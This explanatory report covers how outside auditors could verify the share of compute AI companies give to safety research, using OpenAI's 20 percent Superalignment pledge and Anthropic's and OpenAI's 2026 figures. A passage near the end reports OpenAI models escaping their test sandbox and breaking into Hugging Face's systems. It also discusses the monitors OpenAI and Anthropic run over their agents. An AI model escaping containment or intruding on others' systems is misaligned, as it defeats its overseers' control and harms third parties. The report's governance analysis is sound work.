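# Verifying how much computing power AI companies give to safety research

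## How computing time is counted and what an audit must establish

Compute is the processing that AI chips do, or the capacity to do it. AI companies buy or rent it in very large amounts, and some have promised or claimed that a stated share goes to safety research, meaning work to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent is the best-known case. People outside the companies have had no way to check such figures. Whether they could check them depends on what the machines record and which total the percentage is based on.

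### Chips, schedulers and GPU-hours

An AI chip is a processor suited to the arithmetic that neural networks need. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type originally designed to render images, while Google, Amazon and Huawei design AI chips of their own. A cluster is a group of AI chips joined by fast networking to work as one machine. A workload is any computing job that runs on a cluster. Training adjusts a model's parameters, inference uses a trained model to produce output, and a research experiment often involves both.

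Researchers submit jobs to a scheduler, a program that queues them, determines when and where each one starts, and records who ran it, on how many chips and for how long. These records are the cluster's job accounting, and their basic unit is the GPU-hour, which is one chip allocated or used for one hour. A job that holds 512 chips for ten hours counts as 5,120 GPU-hours even if the chips spend half of that time waiting for data. Navify's *SLURM Usage Tracking & Reporting* warns users of its cluster that Slurm, a common scheduler, counts the chips requested for a job, and that they need other tools to see how busy those chips were.

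AI companies divide the same hardware among four uses. Serving customers, known as inference, takes a large part. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates computing capacity from company disclosures, financial filings and its own analysis of data centres. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly equally between inference and research and development.

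Capabilities research, which makes AI systems more able, includes much more than training new models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final runs behind released models took 9.6 percent of spending on computing for research and development at OpenAI, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, the last two being Chinese companies. The rest went to trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. Safety research competes with all of this for computing power, and it often uses the same tools on the same models. The last use is idle reserve, which consists of chips that an operator keeps free for a peak in customer demand or for a large job about to start.

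Outsiders can rarely see even how a company divides its compute into broad categories. For 2024, Epoch AI had press reports of documents OpenAI had shared with investors, which gave separate figures for "training" and "research" compute. Epoch AI could not find out how OpenAI distinguished the two, so it combined them.

### One week on a cluster of 10,000 chips

A cluster of 10,000 identical GPUs offers 1,680,000 GPU-hours in a 168-hour week. If a safety team's experiments use 60,000 of those GPU-hours, the team has used 3.6 percent of capacity. But if all jobs together used only 1,200,000 GPU-hours, the team had 5 percent of the compute in use. The company could truthfully report either figure.

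Other denominators are possible. SchedMD's *sreport*, the manual page for Slurm's reporting tool, defines "allocated" time as time when machines had active jobs or an active reservation, with some exceptions such as maintenance. Reserved chips therefore count as allocated even when nobody uses them. "Down" is time when machines were out of service. The remaining time is either idle or "planned", Slurm's term for time when jobs were waiting but could not start because of limits on time or size. Suppose the 480,000 hours without a running job consist of 200,000 in unused reservations, 80,000 down and 200,000 idle, and half of the 1,200,000 working hours go to customers.

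| Denominator | GPU-hours | Share of a team that used 60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All chips, all week | 1,680,000 | 3.6% |
| Allocated time, with reservations | 1,400,000 | 4.3% |
| Time in which jobs ran | 1,200,000 | 5.0% |
| Research and development only | 600,000 | 10.0% |

The numerator also depends on how idle time is counted. Slurm splits the idle time of a reservation evenly among the accounts with access to it. If the safety team had sole use of a reservation and left 40,000 hours of it idle, its account would include those hours and show a total of 100,000, or 7.1 percent of allocated time. That may well be the right number for a promise to make compute available, but it is the wrong one for a claim about research done.

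Gaps like these also occur on real clusters. *sreport syntax for TRES/GPU usage*, a message to the Slurm users' mailing list, includes a report that the administrator of a small cluster posted for July 2023 to August 2024. The cluster's GPUs were allocated 50.36 percent of the time and down 3.59 percent. Leaving the unallocated hours out of the total would roughly double any team's share.

### From hours to computation

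A GPU-hour measures time on a chip, and the calculation done in that time varies. Denain and Wu convert between money and computation with a formula whose core is

GPU-hours = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600),

where utilisation is the fraction of the chip's theoretical speed that the work achieves. For the Nvidia chip in their estimate the peak is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and they assume a utilisation of 15 to 35 percent for the main phase of training. One hour then yields between about 5 × 10¹⁷ and 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations. Experiments tend to have lower utilisation than final training runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs. A research team can thus hold a fair share of the GPU-hours and do a smaller share of the arithmetic, with nobody cheating.

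Chips also differ in power from one generation to the next, so a fleet of mixed ages has to be counted in a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent, named after Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* bases it on the peak number of 8-bit operations (calculations on low-precision numbers) a chip can do per second. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) gives figures by which one H100 equals about 1.5 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, and Amazon's older chips are about a quarter as powerful as a Trainium2. One of the older chips therefore equals about a sixth of an H100.

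Now suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 chips are H100s, 2,000 are the older Amazon type, and the safety team got only the older ones. Its 60,000 chip-hours convert to 10,000 H100-equivalent hours. Weekly capacity falls much less, from 1,680,000 chip-hours to 1,400,000 H100-equivalent hours, so the safety team's share drops from 3.6 percent to 0.7 percent.

Even the rate for converting chips into H100 equivalents depends on the work. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which models work through long tasks in many steps, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity in 8-bit operations had grown 2.6-fold. The agentic figure is based on a new index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. A newer chip can therefore be worth more H100s for one job than for another, so an auditor would want the rate in writing before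 seeing the results.

### Three questions inside one percentage

A company that says X percent of its compute went to safety research is making three claims, and it can be right about two of them and wrong about the third.

Completeness means that all the compute in scope was counted. It mainly affects the denominator, and most of the evidence for it is outside the scheduler, in purchase records, leases, cloud invoices, chip inventories and the power capacity of buildings. By default, Slurm's reports cover only the local cluster, so even a flawless report from one cluster is no evidence about another. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Renting complicates the count, but the providers hold bills that an auditor can compare with the AI company's count.

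The total compute used by Google's and Meta's AI laboratories is hard to determine because they share chips with the parent company's other businesses. Epoch AI's first guess is that each laboratory uses about half of its parent's compute. Its 90 percent interval for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 is about 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. If the laboratory gave 50,000 of these to safety research, an outsider could put the share anywhere between 2 and 5 percent. An audit must also define which activities count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), which proposes seven principles for accounting standards, lists this choice among the key difficulties.

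A record is accurate if it correctly states what ran, where and for how long. Records can be inaccurate even when nobody has falsified them. SchedMD warns that on some clusters where jobs share resources, the accounts "can easily grow to values greater than the actual utilization". An auditor can check accuracy by comparing the scheduler's records with evidence the scheduler does not control, such as readings from chips or power meters, or the result of rerunning a recorded workload. Hardware attestation, in which the chip signs a statement about what software it loaded, is another source of such evidence.

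An audit must establish whether work recorded as safety research was classified correctly. The scheduler Slurm can add up computing hours by account, or by a label called a "workload characterization key", so one command can produce a total for safety. But people choose the accounts and labels, and Slurm does not check them against the purpose of the code. Someone who knows the field has to examine the research plans, code and results, talk to the researchers, and judge the work against a definition fixed beforehand. Some cases will still be unclear. For example, training that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may prevent harm and also improve the product, so two honest reviewers could divide those hours differently.

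Errors can multiply even if every record is accurate. In the example, the 5 percent share is 60,000 hours out of 1,200,000. If the company left out a second cluster that was equally busy and did no safety work, the true share is 2.5 percent. If, in addition, a third of the safety team's hours went to tuning a product, the true share is 1.7 percent.

Financial auditors break statements down in much the same way. The IAASB's *ISA 315 (Revised 2019)* is the international standard on how auditors identify the risk of material misstatement in accounts. According to Audit Assistant's *Key Concept 1 Audit Risk*, paragraph A190 of the standard lists completeness, accuracy and classification among the assertions an auditor considers, along with others such as occurrence and cutoff. Safety research, however, has no equivalent of accountants' long-established rules for what counts as, say, a capital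 expense.

### Why compute is the easier thing to check

Despite these complications, specialists in AI governance regard compute as easier to verify than any other input to an AI system. The standard case for this view is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), whose nineteen authors include OpenAI staff and academics at several universities. The paper names four properties of compute.

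Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on four properties: detectability, excludability, quantifiability and concentration of supply. Compute is detectable because large clusters need large buildings, cooling and electricity. By their figures, a server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, which puts the example cluster at nearly 13 megawatts before cooling. Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and quantifiable because auditors can count chips and look up their specifications. Its supply is concentrated in a few companies. When they wrote, TSMC alone manufactured most of the world's advanced AI chips, with lithography machines that came only from ASML. They rate data and algorithms "low" for detectability and no better than "medium" on the other properties, and human talent "low" for quantifiability.

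For an audit of shares, excludability matters less than what economists call rivalry, which means that one user's consumption leaves less for others. Two users can copy the same dataset, but if one uses an hour of a chip's full capacity, that hour is unavailable to the other. The shares of a cluster's time given to different uses can therefore add up to 100 percent, and moving an hour into the safety total should reduce the total for another use.

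The four properties help most with completeness and little with classification. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, that finding a data centre does not reveal which models are in it. Identifying the models would require the owner to monitor and report how customers use the machines, which raises privacy concerns.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board, a group of scientists who advise the Secretary-General, makes a similar argument in *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief published on 13 June 2025. The brief is the board's independent assessment, not a UN position. It lists "the amount and allocation of compute resources (to training and/or inference)" among the properties that could be verified "today or in the near future", along with the location of compute, the provenance of training data, and compliance with safety evaluation protocols. The board identifies four ways to check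 these properties: audits by people, software records that are hard to falsify, hardware mechanisms, and whistleblower protection.

The brief is more cautious about timing than that list suggests. Sophisticated checks built into chips would take a few years to reach enough of the world's hardware, so the board would start with self-reporting, cryptographic audit trails or both. For hardware checks that rival states could rely on, the brief found expert estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

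The Scientific Advisory Board has in mind an allocation between training and inference, which does not separate safety work from capabilities work. Both kinds of researchers train models and run finished ones. Safety researchers, for instance, train a model with a planted fault to see whether a test finds it, and run finished models many thousands of times to look for dangerous behaviour. Suppose an auditor confirms that the example cluster spent 500,000 hours on training and 700,000 on inference. The safety team's 60,000 hours could lie entirely in either total, and neither total would change if a product team had done the same amount of training and inference instead.

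## OpenAI's 20 percent pledge to the Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of its compute to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ten months later it disbanded the team at the centre of that research, and people who knew the team's work told a reporter that the team had never received close to that much. OpenAI has since said it is keeping the promise. Both accounts could be true, because OpenAI never made clear what the 20 percent was a share of, who would get it, or when. If the company's stock of chips triples every year, the most generous reading of the pledge would require forty times as much compute as the least generous.

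### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI made the pledge in *Introducing Superalignment*, a post of 5 July 2023 that announced a new research team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. Alignment means making an AI system follow human intent, and the team aimed to solve this within four years for systems far more capable than humans. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level and then "use vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work. The team would also train misaligned models on purpose to test whether its methods caught them, and all of this work takes a lot of chips.

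OpenAI states the pledge twice in the post, in different words. At the top, just after mentioning the new team, it dedicates "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it dedicates the same 20 percent "over the next four years to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", calls the new team its "chief basic research bet", and says it expects many other teams to contribute. The first version suggests that the compute was for the team. The second allows OpenAI to count alignment work by anyone in the company and spreads the commitment over four years without setting a schedule.

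Two more details would affect a later audit. OpenAI said the team's work was in addition to its existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT, so the purpose it named in 2023 was narrower than safety in general. It also did not define "secured", which could mean only chips already running or also chips under contract for later delivery.

Leike repeated the main terms that month on the podcast AXRP. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), he described the pledge as 20 percent of "the compute secured so far" and said the four years would end in mid-2027.

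### Refused requests and the end of the team

On 21 May 2024, Fortune published the first detailed account of how much computing power the team received. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn 2024) drew on about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. They said that OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and that the team's budget was never close to 20 percent of the compute the company had secured by July 2023. Between budget meetings, researchers could request "flex" compute, which was GPU capacity beyond their budget for new projects, but the company's leadership routinely turned down the team's requests. According to the sources, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn's requests for comment.

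Five sources said the team's access to chips got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then reinstated him. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal and never returned to work, and the team lost the one member with enough standing to argue for its compute. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start. The team did publish research, including experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the lack of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas.

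Sutskever and Leike both left in mid-May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". He is the only named source for the shortage, and he gave no figure. OpenAI then told the remaining members of the team, which had numbered about 25, that it was disbanding the group and moving them elsewhere in the company. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike in a public reply and described an approach to safety that put more weight on testing models under development.

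In a letter dated 22 July 2024 (U.S. Senate, 2024), Brian Schatz and four other senators asked OpenAI whether it planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20 percent "of its computing resources" to research on AI safety. If so, they wanted to know the steps it was taking; if not, they wanted the actual percentage. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, answered on 31 July. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024), he said that OpenAI would continue to uphold its promise to allocate 20 percent to safety-related research over multiple years. Because that amounted to a yes, the question about the actual percentage no longer applied.

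Altman posted a similar statement the next day. Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access to its* (2024) reproduces his statement that OpenAI was committed to allocating at least 20 percent of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". In the 2023 post, OpenAI had pledged the computing power to superintelligence alignment, separate from its ordinary product safety work. Altman's 2024 wording covered both. It also left out the words "secured to date", as the senators' question had done, which made the promise sound like a share of all the computing power OpenAI owned or rented.

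A figure for the team's share of computing power became public in April 2026, in a New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that the article drew on memos from Sutskever and other OpenAI staff. According to a summary in the newsletter Tech Brew, the article found that the team got only around 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware. Altman told the New Yorker that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", a category that would be hard to audit.

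### How much 20 percent could have been

Kahn reports that, according to one source, OpenAI never set clear metrics for calculating the 20 percent. The team did not know whether to expect 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent in each, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. To see how much these schedules differ, suppose that OpenAI had 100 units of computing capacity in the year from July 2023, and that this capacity triples every July. One unit running for a year supplies one unit-year of compute.

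| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total in unit-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole fleet, for comparison | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 | 4,000 |
| 20% of the fleet as it grows | 20 | 60 | 180 | 540 | 800 |
| 20% of the 2023 fleet, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% of the 2023 fleet, every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 1% for three years, the rest in year 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |

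The 2023 wording counts against the 800 unit-years, since "secured to date" ties the promise to the fleet that existed on a certain day. That leaves 80 or 20 unit-years. Even with the 80, which is 20 units held for four years, a company could keep its promise and finish with less than one percent of its compute on superalignment. A fixed 20 units is 20 percent of the fleet in the first year, 6.7 percent in the second, 2.2 percent in the third and 0.7 percent in the fourth.

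The reported 1 to 2 percent must refer to the first year, because the team lasted less than a year. If the base is the 2023 fleet, the team had 1 or 2 units, far short of 20 and also of the 5 that an even spread over four years would require. But Tech Brew's summary doesn't specify the base, and real fleets grow month by month. If the fleet had reached 250 units by May 2024 and the percentage referred to that, 2 percent would be 5 units. That would just about meet the least generous even spread, but not a promise of 20 units.

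If most of the compute was instead due in the final year, 1 or 2 units in the first year would be expected, and OpenAI could not break the promise before mid-2027. The 2023 plan gives this reading some support, since it was to build an automated researcher first and spend heavily on compute afterwards. But a company following such a schedule would probably have told the team, and Kahn's source said that nobody did. It would also have had less reason to disband the team before the heavy spending began.

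Whether OpenAI kept its pledge depends as much on who was to receive the compute as on when. A small share for the Superalignment team cannot by itself refute a claim about the whole company. As a hypothetical example, suppose the pledge was for 20 out of 100 units of compute, and that in the first year the Superalignment team used 2 units, other teams used 3 on superintelligence alignment, and work on the safety of current products used 15. OpenAI would have delivered 2 percent if only the team's use counts, 5 percent if all work on the purpose named in 2023 counts, and the full 20 percent under Altman's 2024 wording. No public evidence shows that other teams used anything close to these amounts.

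Counting contracted computing power as "secured" can instead make the shortfall larger. If OpenAI had 100 units running in July 2023 and contracts for 200 more, the base is 300 units and the promise is 60 rather than 20, compared with the 1 or 2 units the team received.

### Records that would have settled it

A company that budgets compute every quarter would normally hold most of the evidence needed to choose between these accounts. An inventory of OpenAI's fleet on 5 July 2023, with chip types and signed contracts for later delivery, would establish the total to which the 20 percent applies. Once OpenAI said whether the contracts count, an auditor could calculate how much compute it had promised. The Superalignment team was badly placed to answer this completeness question, because researchers know their own budget much better than they know the company's leases.

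The team's quarterly quota would show how much compute OpenAI had set aside, used or not, but not how much the team had asked for. Refused requests are the evidence least likely to appear in a cluster's own records, because a scheduler logs jobs, and a request that a manager declines in a meeting or by email never becomes one. Suppose two teams each used 2 units, but one had asked for 10 more and been refused, while the other had nothing further to run. Their job accounting would look identical. To tell them apart, an auditor would need the flex requests themselves, with the date, size, decision and any reason given.

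A breakdown of hours by chip type would show whether the team used the oldest hardware, as reported. If the 1 to 2 percent is a share of chip-hours, the team's share of the computation was even smaller, because older chips do less computation per hour, as described above. If the figure already accounts for the chips' age, adjusting it again would count their age twice.

An auditor would also want any written schedule running to mid-2027, to tell whether the commitment had been delayed or abandoned. They would also want a list of the projects outside the team that OpenAI counted towards the 20 percent. The list became more important after the team closed, because a usage report for its old account would then show zero even though some of the research continued under other names. Only someone who knew the projects could work out the total computing hours. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance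 researcher at OpenAI, told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that some of the remaining staff had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. He also estimated that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of very advanced AI were left.

OpenAI could have shown the documents to an accountant under a confidentiality agreement, without any special hardware or cryptography. The accountant's main concern would have been whether the documents were complete and unaltered. Instead, the public learned of the shortfall from former OpenAI employees.

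### Testimony in place of technical proof

If staff can expose a broken promise without any access to logs, a regulator might deliberately rely on them. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project proposes ways to slow AI development in the United States. One proposal would require companies to devote a minimum share of their compute, such as 70 percent, to serving outside customers. The group suggests that interviewing whistleblowers and protecting them legally might be enough to verify that share if the government is willing to impose harsh penalties. It would still prefer government or third-party auditors with access like that of privileged employees.

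The case for interviews rests on how many people know. If each of n employees who are aware of a false report would disclose it with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each person has a 5 percent chance of revealing a shortfall, the chance that at least one does is 72 percent for 25 people, about the size of the Superalignment team, and 14 percent for three. A 72 percent chance of exposure, combined with a large penalty, would deter most executives. So interviews should work best against a shortfall that affects a whole team every day, and much less well against a changed spreadsheet total that three people in finance have seen.

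The formula assumes that employees decide independently, but at OpenAI they shared a reason to keep quiet. Kahn's sources insisted on anonymity because they feared for their jobs, their vested shares, or both. Departing employees had to sign agreements that let OpenAI take back vested equity if they criticised the company. Altman said that he had not known of the provision, that OpenAI had never used it, and that it was changing the paperwork. In a letter to OpenAI, US Senator Grassley (2024) expressed concern that its agreements might be stifling legally protected disclosures to regulators. In his reply to the other senators, Kwon promised that OpenAI would not enforce non-disparagement agreements, except mutual ones. A threat that applies to all 25 people can make every one of them less likely to disclose, which is why the AI Futures Project pairs interviews with protections.

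OpenAI has since given some outsiders a way to talk to its staff. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announces a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Its protocols include a part on "employee discussions and attestation". OpenAI describes the pilot's purpose as an independent evaluation of model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. Checking what share of compute goes to safety research would be a separate task, but it could use the same interviews.

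The argument for interviews probably does not carry over from serving customers to safety research. An engineer can usually tell whether a cluster is answering customers' requests, but whether an experiment counts as safety research is much less obvious. The AI Futures Project itself expects regulators to find that distinction very hard to make, since most research will probably be a mixture of safety and other work. Insiders can still explain what a project was for, which would help an auditor classify it if the auditor also hears from colleagues who would classify it differently.

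Insiders are less able to supply measurements. Fortune's sources said that the team got far less than 20 percent, but the article contains no figure for what the team did get or for OpenAI's whole fleet. The New Yorker's range of 1 to 2 percent is more precise, but under some readings of the pledge, OpenAI would have complied at 2 percent and not at 1 percent. The two articles can't be assumed to confirm each other independently, because some of the same people may have spoken to both publications.

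Testimony is also much better evidence of a shortfall than of a kept promise. Members of one team can report that they went without chips, but a company-wide figure would need the chip hours of every other team, which they cannot vouch for. Silence proves little, because staff may be content, afraid or unaware of the total. Witnesses can also speak only about the period they saw. The pledge's four years run until mid-2027, but there has been no Superalignment team to notice a shortfall since May 2024.

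## The safety shares that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2026

People argued for years over OpenAI's pledge without a usable figure from the company. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that safety work had taken about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development during one week in July. OpenAI has also given numbers, but they describe the overhead of monitoring its models and the movement of chips between projects. Each of these percentages is measured against a different total, and within a day of Anthropic's announcement some news outlets had reported its figure as a share of the wrong total.

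### What Anthropic measured

The figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post published on 17 September 2026. Days earlier, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the leading AI developers to coordinate a slowdown. To inform that debate, Anthropic proposed measuring the share of its research that AI does, how well the company oversees its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision), and how it divides its compute.

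Anthropic included the third metric because it considers compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and development, and so a possible way to slow it (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, the options Anthropic discussed include reserving compute for safety work and limiting the share available to AI research agents. Companies could therefore be required to devote a minimum share of compute to safety, which would give them more reason to label work generously as safety research.

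The measurement covers 13 to 20 July 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) gives alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and evaluation tests as examples of what counted as safety. Safety work took 6 percent of all AI research and development compute that week, and 12 percent of the portion that AI agents directed.

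The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* reports that Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it classed as capability work any compute that advanced safety and capability equally. This choice can change the safety share substantially. Suppose that research and development used 1,000,000 GPU-hours in the week, that 60,000 of them went to safety, and that another 100,000 served both ends equally. Anthropic's rule would give a safety share of 6 percent. Splitting the mixed hours evenly would give 11 percent, and counting them all as safety would give 16 percent.

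The rule does lower the result, and Anthropic deserves some credit for choosing it, but it only covers borderline work. If somebody labelled a project as safety research and it mainly improved the product, its hours still count as safety. The calculation also covers only research and development, so it excludes the chips that answer customers' requests and presumably the filters that screen those requests for dangerous content.

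### Sorting errors and the choice of week

An auditor would want to know how Anthropic decided which jobs were safety work. A company can classify jobs by team account, by labels that researchers choose, or by having a model read a description of each job. A model can sort thousands of jobs quickly, but it introduces a new source of error. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that its measurements in general lack standard methods and that having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work carries risk.

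Whatever the method, its errors affect the reported share according to

reported share = s(1 − m) + (1 − s)f,

where s is the true safety share, m is the fraction of safety compute that the sorting misses, and f is the fraction of all other compute that it wrongly counts as safety. If the true share is 6 percent, missing a tenth of the safety compute lowers the result by 0.6 points. Wrongly counting just one percent of the other compute raises it by 0.94 points, because there is so much more of it. A company with a true share of 3 percent would report 6 percent if it missed nothing and mislabelled about 3 percent of the rest.

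An auditor could catch that overstatement fairly easily. Half of the hours in the reported safety total would be wrongly included, and a random sample of 50 GPU-hours from that total would almost certainly expose the error. Understatement is much harder to find. If the sorting misses a tenth of a true 6 percent, safety work makes up about 0.6 percent of the hours filed as capability work, and a sample of 50 of those hours would usually contain none. Testing whether Anthropic's 6 percent is too low would therefore take a much larger review than testing whether it is too high.

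A safety share measured over a single week also depends on what other work the company is running that week. If safety teams use a steady 60,000 GPU-hours a week, their share is 10 percent when research and development uses 600,000 GPU-hours in total, but it falls to 4 percent when a large training run raises the total to 1,500,000.

Anthropic chose which week to measure and published the result about eight weeks later. If a company's weekly share averages 6 percent and varies independently from week to week with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest share in eight weeks will average about 8 percent. There is no sign that Anthropic searched for a flattering week, and The Indian Express reports that the company will publish its measurements regularly, which would reduce the benefit of doing so. An auditor could rule out such selection by picking a week at random after the quarter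 ends or by requesting data for the whole quarter.

### How 6 percent became "6% to 12%"

Scripps News reported that Anthropic devoted between 6 and 12 percent of its "computing resources" to "safety monitoring", depending on the task. Ghaffary reported nearly the same in Bloomberg's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. A reader of either story would conclude that Anthropic uses up to 12 percent of its compute to monitor its models.

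The stories presented a share of research and development compute as a share of all compute, which makes safety's share look larger. Safety's share of Anthropic's total compute is 6 percent multiplied by the fraction that goes to research and development. If that fraction were one half, as Epoch AI estimates it was at OpenAI in 2025, safety work would have taken 3 percent of the total, and if it were three quarters, 4.5 percent. Both figures are illustrations, since the actual split in that July week may have been different.

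The two figures do not form a range either. Research that agents direct is part of all research and development, so the 6 percent already contains the 12 percent. If agents directed a fraction a of the compute, and safety took a share r of the remainder, then

6% = 12% × a + r × (1 − a).

If a is one quarter, r is 4 percent. If a is one half, r is zero, because the agents' safety projects alone would account for the whole 6 percent. So if the two figures are right, agents cannot have directed much more than half of Anthropic's research and development compute that week. An auditor could check the two figures against each other this way before examining any logs.

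Monitoring is also separate from the 6 percent, which is for safety work such as alignment and interpretability. Anthropic reported on monitoring under its second measurement, oversight of agents. In August, about 30,000 agents worked at the same time on its main internal platform, and an automatic monitor blocked roughly one in 47,000 of their decisions. Such a monitor watches all agents, including those that do capabilities research.

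EconoTimes gave another reading of the 12 percent, describing it as the share of research and development compute that went to AI-driven research of every kind. On that reading, the figure would not measure safety research. EconoTimes probably misread it, because Infobae, The Indian Express and Business Today describe it as the safety share within AI-driven research, and the Scripps and Bloomberg stories also treat it as a figure for safety.

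### OpenAI's overhead and its moving chips

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. OpenAI then introduced a monitoring system for its riskiest work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that the system adds about 20 percent to the compute cost of the work it covers and that OpenAI does not intend to bill customers for the extra cost.

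The number happens to match the pledge of 2023, but it has another meaning. If monitoring covers a fraction c of the company's other compute, its share of the new total is

0.2c ÷ (1 + 0.2c).

If monitoring uses 20 percent as much compute as the work it covers, monitoring a tenth of the work takes 2 percent of all compute, monitoring half takes 9 percent, and monitoring everything takes 16.7 percent. Coverage has probably grown since August. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, posted on 18 November 2026, that it now monitored frontier models in most internal and external settings, including every internal deployment in which models use tools. Lighter forms of monitoring may use less than 20 percent, so the share is still hard to estimate.

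Altman's broad 2024 version of the pledge covers running a monitor, though few researchers would call routine monitoring research. With full monitoring coverage at August's overhead, OpenAI could get most of the way to 20 percent without running any research experiments.

OpenAI has also disclosed how it reallocated GPUs between classes of models. On 7 August, early tests suggested that its unreleased model Astra might have hacking abilities at the level OpenAI calls critical, and the company moved the model into more secure environments. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, the GPU allocation for Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent in the following week. The allocation for other classes rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the decline.

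Those three numbers are enough to recover the shares. If A is the earlier allocation for Astra-class models and B the allocation for all the others, then

0.172 × B = 0.85 × 0.592 × A,

which makes B about 2.9 times A. Astra-class models had about a quarter of the GPUs in the analysis before 7 August and about a tenth a week later, while the total fell by roughly 2 percent. OpenAI concluded from this that compute stays valuable when a restriction arrives, because other projects can use it. For an audit of safety shares, the same fact means that a pause in one training run is no evidence of more safety research. The chips may have gone to safety experiments or to training another model, and the allocation by model class looks the same in both cases.

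Even if a shift in compute demonstrably went to safety, the company's total safety share would still be unknown. A company that moves 8 percent of its compute from training new models to safety work could be raising its safety share from 1 to 9 percent or from 10 to 18 percent. It could also move the chips back a month later.

OpenAI came closest to stating a share in February 2026, when Mark Chen, its chief research officer, responded to accounts from current and former employees that the company was moving resources from long-term research to ChatGPT. In The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), he said that "long-term, foundational research" accounted for the majority of OpenAI's compute and investment. If about half of OpenAI's compute served customers, this could be true across the company only if nearly all the rest went to long-term research. Chen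 may have meant a majority of research compute or used a broad definition of "long-term".

| Figure | Base of the percentage | What is missing for a safety share of all compute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 6% to safety work | Research and development compute, one week | The part of all compute that research and development took |
| Anthropic: 12% to safety work | The portion of that compute directed by agents | The size of that portion, and safety work outside it |
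| OpenAI: about 20% for monitoring | Compute of the work under monitoring | The extent of coverage, and all safety research |
| OpenAI: 59.2% fall | Earlier allocation for Astra-class models | The purpose of the work that received the chips |
| OpenAI: "majority" | Unclear | A definition, and the safety part of long-term research |

The Irish Times also reports that OpenAI's researchers must apply to top executives for computing "credits" and that executives often turned down people who did not work on language models, or gave them too little to test their ideas. Those applications would be as useful to an auditor as the Superalignment team's requests for flex compute.

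### The case that a low share can mislead

Anthropic argues that compute is an imperfect measure of investment in safety. Some safety research depends more on human expertise than on chips, and it usually needs less compute than training a very large model. A study of why one model deceived its users might take five researchers months but use fewer GPU-hours than one day of a large training run.

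A formula from the debate about Anthropic's speed helps to judge how strong this argument is. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which progress in AI software is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

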